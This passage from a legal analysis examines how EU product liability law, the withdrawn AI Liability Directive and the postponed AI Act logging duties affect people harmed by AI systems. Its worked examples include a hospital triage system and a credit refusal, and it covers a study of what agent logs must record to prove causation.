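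Her injury clearly counts as damage. She sues the provider and submits her hospital record, which shows her symptoms and waiting time, along with a cardiologist's opinion that she needed immediate attention. This should make her claim plausible. The court can then order the provider to disclose its test results for women with heart attacks, its risk assessment, and any reports of similar errors from other hospitals.

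The log of her own visit may show which symptoms the nurse entered, which version of the system was running and how it ranked her. If the provider stores that log, the court can order the provider to disclose it. If only the hospital stores it, she depends on national procedural law to obtain it. Data protection law may also entitle her to a copy of her own data, but not to the records of other patients that could reveal a pattern.

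One wrong ranking does not prove a defect, because the public cannot expect a triage system to be right every time. It is also not an obvious malfunction when the symptoms were ambiguous, though ranking an unconscious patient as the least urgent might be. The claimant needs evidence of a wider weakness, and the provider's test results are the most promising source. If they show that the system often gives women with heart attacks a low priority, she has strong evidence of a defect. If the provider defies the order to disclose them, the court presumes a defect.

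She must then connect the defect to her injury. Heart damage after delayed treatment is typical of a system that underestimates heart attacks, so the court can presume the link. The provider might rebut the presumption by proving that the damage was complete before she arrived, or that she would have waited four hours anyway because every doctor was busy. The hospital's records would be important for both arguments.

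Under Article 13, a mistake by another person, such as the nurse, does not reduce the provider's liability as manufacturer if a defect also caused the damage. This is a major advantage over the AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded many cases in which a person acted on a system's advice.

If the test results are unremarkable and the log is missing, her claim depends on why it is missing. If the system could not record logs, she can probably rely on the presumption of defect, but she still has to show that a defect likely caused her injury. If the hospital lawfully deleted the log, she can argue only that proof is excessively difficult, and the cardiologist's opinion about a single ranking may not be enough to show that a defect is likely.

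### Deadlines and deleted evidence

The time limits make such a loss quite possible. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knows, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. The AI Act's general minimum for keeping logs is only six months. If the patient learns in March 2030 that the system has misjudged other women, she can sue until March 2033, but the hospital may have deleted her log in September 2029. She could argue that six months was too short, since the retention period must suit the system's purpose, but the log would still be missing even if a court agreed.

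Providers must keep the technical documentation for much longer. Their duty ends ten years after the product entered the market, which in this example is January 2039, and a claim under the directive normally expires at the same time. If an injury takes many years to appear, however, the claimant has up to 25 years. Wagner would have preferred no final cut-off for such injuries, but the provider may have lawfully destroyed the documentation by the time anyone brings a late claim.

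### National laws and later review

Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Unless the directive allows it, they may not give claimants more or less protection than it provides, so national rules on disclosure and presumptions should be similar.

Germany's Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 8 October 2026, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that day and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. The government's bill followed Articles 9 and 10 closely.

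Austria is late in transposing the directive. Its justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so until Austria passes its law, an injured person there cannot rely directly on Article 9 or 10 against a private provider. Austrian courts would, however, have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

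Article 19 requires member states to publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in product liability cases, and the Commission to collect them in a public database. EU Reporter (2024) described the database as a way to explain how courts apply the new rules. It could also help claimants prove that an injury is typical of a certain defect, since, under recital 47, courts are to look mainly at similar cases. The duty to publish does not cover settlements or unappealed judgments, so many disputes about missing logs may never appear in the database.

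The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. Its report must cover the costs and benefits of transposition, how the EU compares with other OECD countries, and whether companies can get product liability insurance. The directive does not specifically require the report to cover how often claimants obtained records or what happened when records were missing.

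## Since 2025: the fault directive withdrawn and the logging duties postponed

The Product Liability Directive does not help people whose loss is purely financial, and it seldom helps people suing the organisation that used an AI system. The AI Liability Directive would have given many of them access to evidence, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025. A year later, the EU postponed the record-keeping duties that both liability laws were meant to build on.

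### How the AI Liability Directive ended

The European Commission updated the proposal in July 2024 to match the final AI Act's wording, and Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee planned a draft report for June 2025. But in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers.

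Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology commissioner, gave as a further reason that the directive would have led member states to "apply the rules in different ways" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, also mentions calls for simpler digital regulation.

Some critics suspected American pressure, because the announcement came during an AI summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist member of the European Parliament, asked for the Commission's documents on the decision and sued the Commission in the EU's General Court when he got no answer. According to Verfassungsblog, American influence is possible, but the proposal was already in trouble.

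Industry representatives argued that the Product Liability Directive already dealt with liability, while consumer groups had welcomed the extra rules, according to Euronews (2025). The industry representatives overlooked the claims that directive excludes. Virkkunen's reason is also weak, since national rules differ even more without a directive. Verfassungsblog concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than companies, which would have needed experts in each country's liability law anyway.

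The lack of agreement is a better reason for the withdrawal. In May 2025, Parliament's Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked for its rejection. But when the Commission predicted that no agreement would be reached, the Legal Affairs Committee had not yet drafted a position, and Poland, which then chaired the Council, still wanted to work on the proposal.

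Parliament could have asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against suing (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributes the result to firm centre-right opposition and to progressive members who feared harming their case in another lawsuit.

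### What remains for fault claims

A person who sues for negligence now depends on national law for both the right to compensation and access to evidence. In Germany, section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court order a litigant or a third party to produce a document that one of the litigants has referred to. The claimant must identify the document fairly precisely, which the AI Act will make easier because Annex IV lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. German courts can also require a company that alone knows the facts to describe them in detail instead of simply denying the claim.

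Under Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can order a company to preserve or produce evidence before a lawsuit begins if the applicant has a legitimate reason. An applicant in France might therefore secure a log before the company deletes it, which would be harder in Germany.

Trade secrets are another source of variation. Verfassungsblog contrasts a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which protected a credit agency's scoring formula, with a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague, which found that an automated welfare fraud detection system violated human rights. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that a company relying on trade secrets against a data protection request must submit the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling helps people understand decisions about themselves,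 but it does not give them the provider's test results for other people.

National courts can also use the AI Act to decide what a careful company would have done. If the Act requires a bank to monitor its scoring system and the bank never does, a judge may treat the failure as evidence of negligence.

### Germany's rule on protective statutes

Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code goes beyond easing proof and makes a person liable for culpably breaching a statute intended to protect others. The protective-purpose condition applies here too, so the claimant must show that the statute protects individuals as well as the general public, that she belongs to the protected group, and that the statute guards against the kind of damage she suffered.

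The rule matters for the woman who lost her deposit after an automated credit refusal. Germany's general negligence rule, section 823(1), protects life, health, property and similar rights, but does not cover purely financial loss. Section 823(2) can cover it if the breached statute was meant to prevent that loss.

It can also ease the burden of proof. Once a claimant proves a breach of a sufficiently specific rule, German courts usually presume that the defendant was at fault. If the harm is of the kind that a safety rule is meant to prevent, they often accept this as provisional proof of causation. A German claimant could thus get something close to the presumption in the withdrawn directive.

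German scholars dispute whether the AI Act is a protective statute. Supporters point to its stated aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Opponents see it as market regulation that authorities enforce with fines. The Act gives individuals only a right to an explanation and a right to complain, as Verfassungsblog observes, and opponents can argue that this suggests lawmakers did not intend a right to damages. An intermediate view is that each duty should be assessed separately. The rules on training data, accuracy and human oversight protect people fairly directly, whereas registration mainly serves the authorities.

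The diesel emissions litigation supports a broad reading. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that EU vehicle approval rules did not protect a buyer's financial interests. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that they did protect individual buyers, and the German court then awarded compensation under section 823(2). EU product rules can therefore protect individuals even when authorities enforce them. However, the EU court relied partly on the certificate of conformity that a car buyer receives, and a rejected borrower receives nothing comparable from the provider of a scoring system.

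The intermediate view is the most convincing, but it leaves the logging duties in doubt, for the same reasons as under the Product Liability Directive. A claimant would do better to rely on the rules about data or oversight and use the logs to prove that the company broke those rules.

### The postponed duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's documentation and logging duties. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain these duties and the rules on data, accuracy, risk management and human oversight, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

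According to recital 40, technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. In recital 2, the European Parliament and Council said that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that they wanted to help companies without reducing protection. The lack of standards is a fair reason for postponement, because a provider can hardly follow a standard that does not exist. But the postponement does reduce protection for people harmed before the new dates, since nobody had to create the records they may need.

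The Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, almost a year before the first of these dates and almost 20 months before the second. The gap affects its presumptions as follows:

| Basis of the presumption | Before the AI Act duties apply | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose evidence | Works for records the company has | Works the same way, but companies must hold more records |
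| Breach of a mandatory safety requirement | Cannot rest on AI Act logging, but can rest on other safety law in force | Can probably rest on a missing logging function |
| Obvious malfunction | Works | Works |
| Damage typical of a proven defect | Works | Works |
| Excessively difficult proof | Works, and missing logs may help to show the difficulty | Works, but good logs may make the difficulty harder to show |

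Claims under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code face the same obstacle, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. Courts can still ask whether a reasonably careful company would have kept logs even without a legal obligation, and for a surgical robot they may well find that it would have.

One AI Act duty that could produce evidence already applies. Mahale points out that since 2 August 2026, Article 73(6) has required providers to investigate serious incidents. Until they inform the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Article 73(6) does not specify which records the investigation should use, and its present scope is uncertain, like that of Article 86, because the classification rules have been postponed.

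### Systems already on the market

Some systems will never be subject to the logging duty. Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to recital 39, the exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling others without new obligations as long as the design stays the same.

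If a provider first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and is still selling the same version in 2030, a job applicant rejected that year cannot rely on the AI Act's logging duty. The hospital triage system from the earlier example could also be exempt if the provider had sold the same model before December 2027. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

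The Product Liability Directive has no comparable exemption for unchanged models. A unit sold in 2028 may therefore come under the new liability rules even though the provider has no logging duty for it. But many AI systems change often, and a significant redesign brings them under the AI Act. Providers may then argue that an update was minor, which would make the description of design changes in their own files important evidence.

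### Logging duties in other product laws

Some sectoral laws contain their own logging duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remains available for one year. The Commission still has to add requirements matching the AI Act's, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

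A worker injured by such a machine in 2027 could therefore base a presumption of defect on the missing recording function, if the court accepts that the function was meant to prevent injuries. The manufacturer will object that the regulation requires the data solely to show an authority that the machine conforms. This would be a strong argument against the presumption but a weaker one against disclosing existing data, because the Product Liability Directive's disclosure rule covers any relevant evidence the defendant has.

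EU medical device law already requires detailed technical documentation but has no general logging duty like the one in Article 12. Until August 2028, a patient can rely on a breach of the medical device rules, but usually not on a missing log.

German road traffic law has a logging duty designed for victims. Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly automated driving functions to record when control passes between driver and system. After an accident, the owner must arrange for others to receive the data if they need it for a legal claim. The data is normally stored for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act contains neither this right of access nor a longer storage period after harm.

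### The missing standard for logs

Article 12 leaves most log contents open, and the Act relies on a technical standard to supply the details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In June 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write a standard for logging, in a request known as M/613. Mahale found that the request simply tells them to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", so it does not add to what the Act already says about log contents.

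CEN and Cenelec have nonetheless drafted a logging standard, prEN 18229-1, which was open for comments until 20 August 2026. Mahale could not examine its requirements because drafts at that stage are not public. As of September 2026, Mahale had found no recognised standard under the AI Act in the EU's Official Journal. The final logging standard may require much more detail than the request does, but the drafters have not been instructed to make logs useful for proving causation.

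### Whether logs can show causation

Mahale examines what the logs of AI agents would have to contain for that purpose. These agents carry out a task through a series of steps, such as searching a database, calling a model and using a tool. If an agent wrongly refuses a loan, an expert may want to know which step caused the error.

Mahale tests possible methods on a simulated chain of four steps:

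1. An irrelevant step produces 0 or 1 at random.
2. A retrieval step, which is decisive, also produces 0 or 1 at random.
3. Another irrelevant step does the same.
4. An executing step copies the retrieval's result nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval result and the executing step's result. In Mahale's example, both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

An expert can measure a step's effect by repeating it many times and comparing the average new outcome with the original. In one version of this measure, all later steps also make new random draws, so repeating the irrelevant opening step changes the retrieval that comes after it. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, and the irrelevant step scores -0.50. Repeating the retrieval, which is the decisive step, produces the same average and therefore the same score. Mahale proves that the two scores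 match on every run of this chain, so more testing cannot separate them.

A better measure reuses the random draws from the original run in the later steps. Repeating the opening step then no longer affects the retrieval, so the opening step scores zero. The retrieval still scores -0.50.

This measure fails in about one run in ten, when the executing step reverses the retrieval. Changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 then lowers one half of the outcome and raises the other half equally, so the retrieval scores zero even though it was the decisive step. If the expert holds the executing step fixed, the retrieval has an effect of 0.25. A provider could therefore wrongly present a score of zero as proof that its component did nothing. The two changes cancel exactly only when both halves have equal weight, which Mahale kept as the worst case.

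The choice of method can also determine who appears responsible. Mahale compared the improved measure with Shah's rule, which looks for the point at which the outcome became inevitable. Shah's rule selected the executing step in all 60 simulated runs, while Mahale's measure selected the retrieval in 52. Both answers are defensible, but if different companies supplied the database and the tool that acted on it, each would prefer the method that attributes the outcome to the other's product.

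To make such tests possible, a log must record more than inputs and outputs. Mahale's main requirements are:

- the order and type of the steps, with the input and output of each
- the fixed rule that turned the steps into a decision
- the key that generated each random draw, and preferably the probabilities of the possible results
- the versions of the model, software and hardware
- the outside data that each tool read, and when it read them

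Recording the keys adds no burden if developers plan for it, but the keys cannot be added afterwards. Turning randomness off is not enough to make outputs repeatable. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab that Mahale cites, a model set to avoid randomness gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts. Mahale also wants companies to keep these logs for ten years, like the technical documentation, and to name who holds each part if several companies run the system.

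Mahale planned to test whether existing monitoring tools identify the steps that caused a decision, but did not run the experiment because no live regulated system was available. The results show how causal analysis can fail on a small artificial chain, but not how often it would fail with a real bank's logs.

Work from 2026 gives further reasons for caution. According to Mahale, a survey by Wang and colleagues of ways to trace evidence in AI agents found no agreed definitions or test procedures for judging records of what an agent did. In a companion study, Mahale examined claims about which internal parts of a model produced a result. Pairs of analyses that made different but defensible technical choices reached opposite conclusions 73.2% of the time. Opposing experts in court could therefore both use defensible methods and still disagree.

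Many claims do not need such fine detail. The triage patient mainly needs the log of her own visit and the system's results for similar patients. The rejected borrower could learn a lot if an expert reran her application with only her sex changed. The expert would need the original input and the same version of the model, but the AI Act does not expressly oblige the provider to keep old versions. Step-by-step analysis becomes more important when several companies supply parts of one agent and blame each other.

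### The 2026 debate on reviving liability rules

Liability came up again in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, during a debate about global AI rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents involving AI agents, which raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a system is on sale.

Socialists and Greens wanted new legislation. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She asked why AI companies should be treated differently, and called for a law that also covers development and testing. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped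 negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that month that fines punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

Van Sparrentak's comparison works less well for injuries, because the Product Liability Directive will treat an AI system much like a charger. But she identifies a real gap when it comes to testing, because a manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it had not put the product on the market.

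Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, said the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet". In her view, European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and the EU must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. She added that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Benifei's objection applies here. Parliament and the Council postponed the parts of that rulebook most useful to claimants.

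The centre-right was divided over liability. Axel Voss, the German conservative who had been responsible for the withdrawn directive in Parliament, proposed an international inspection system with mandatory testing, incident reports and liability requirements.

According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He also said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. A new directive would need the Council's agreement too, so its supporters would have to persuade the national governments that resisted the last one.
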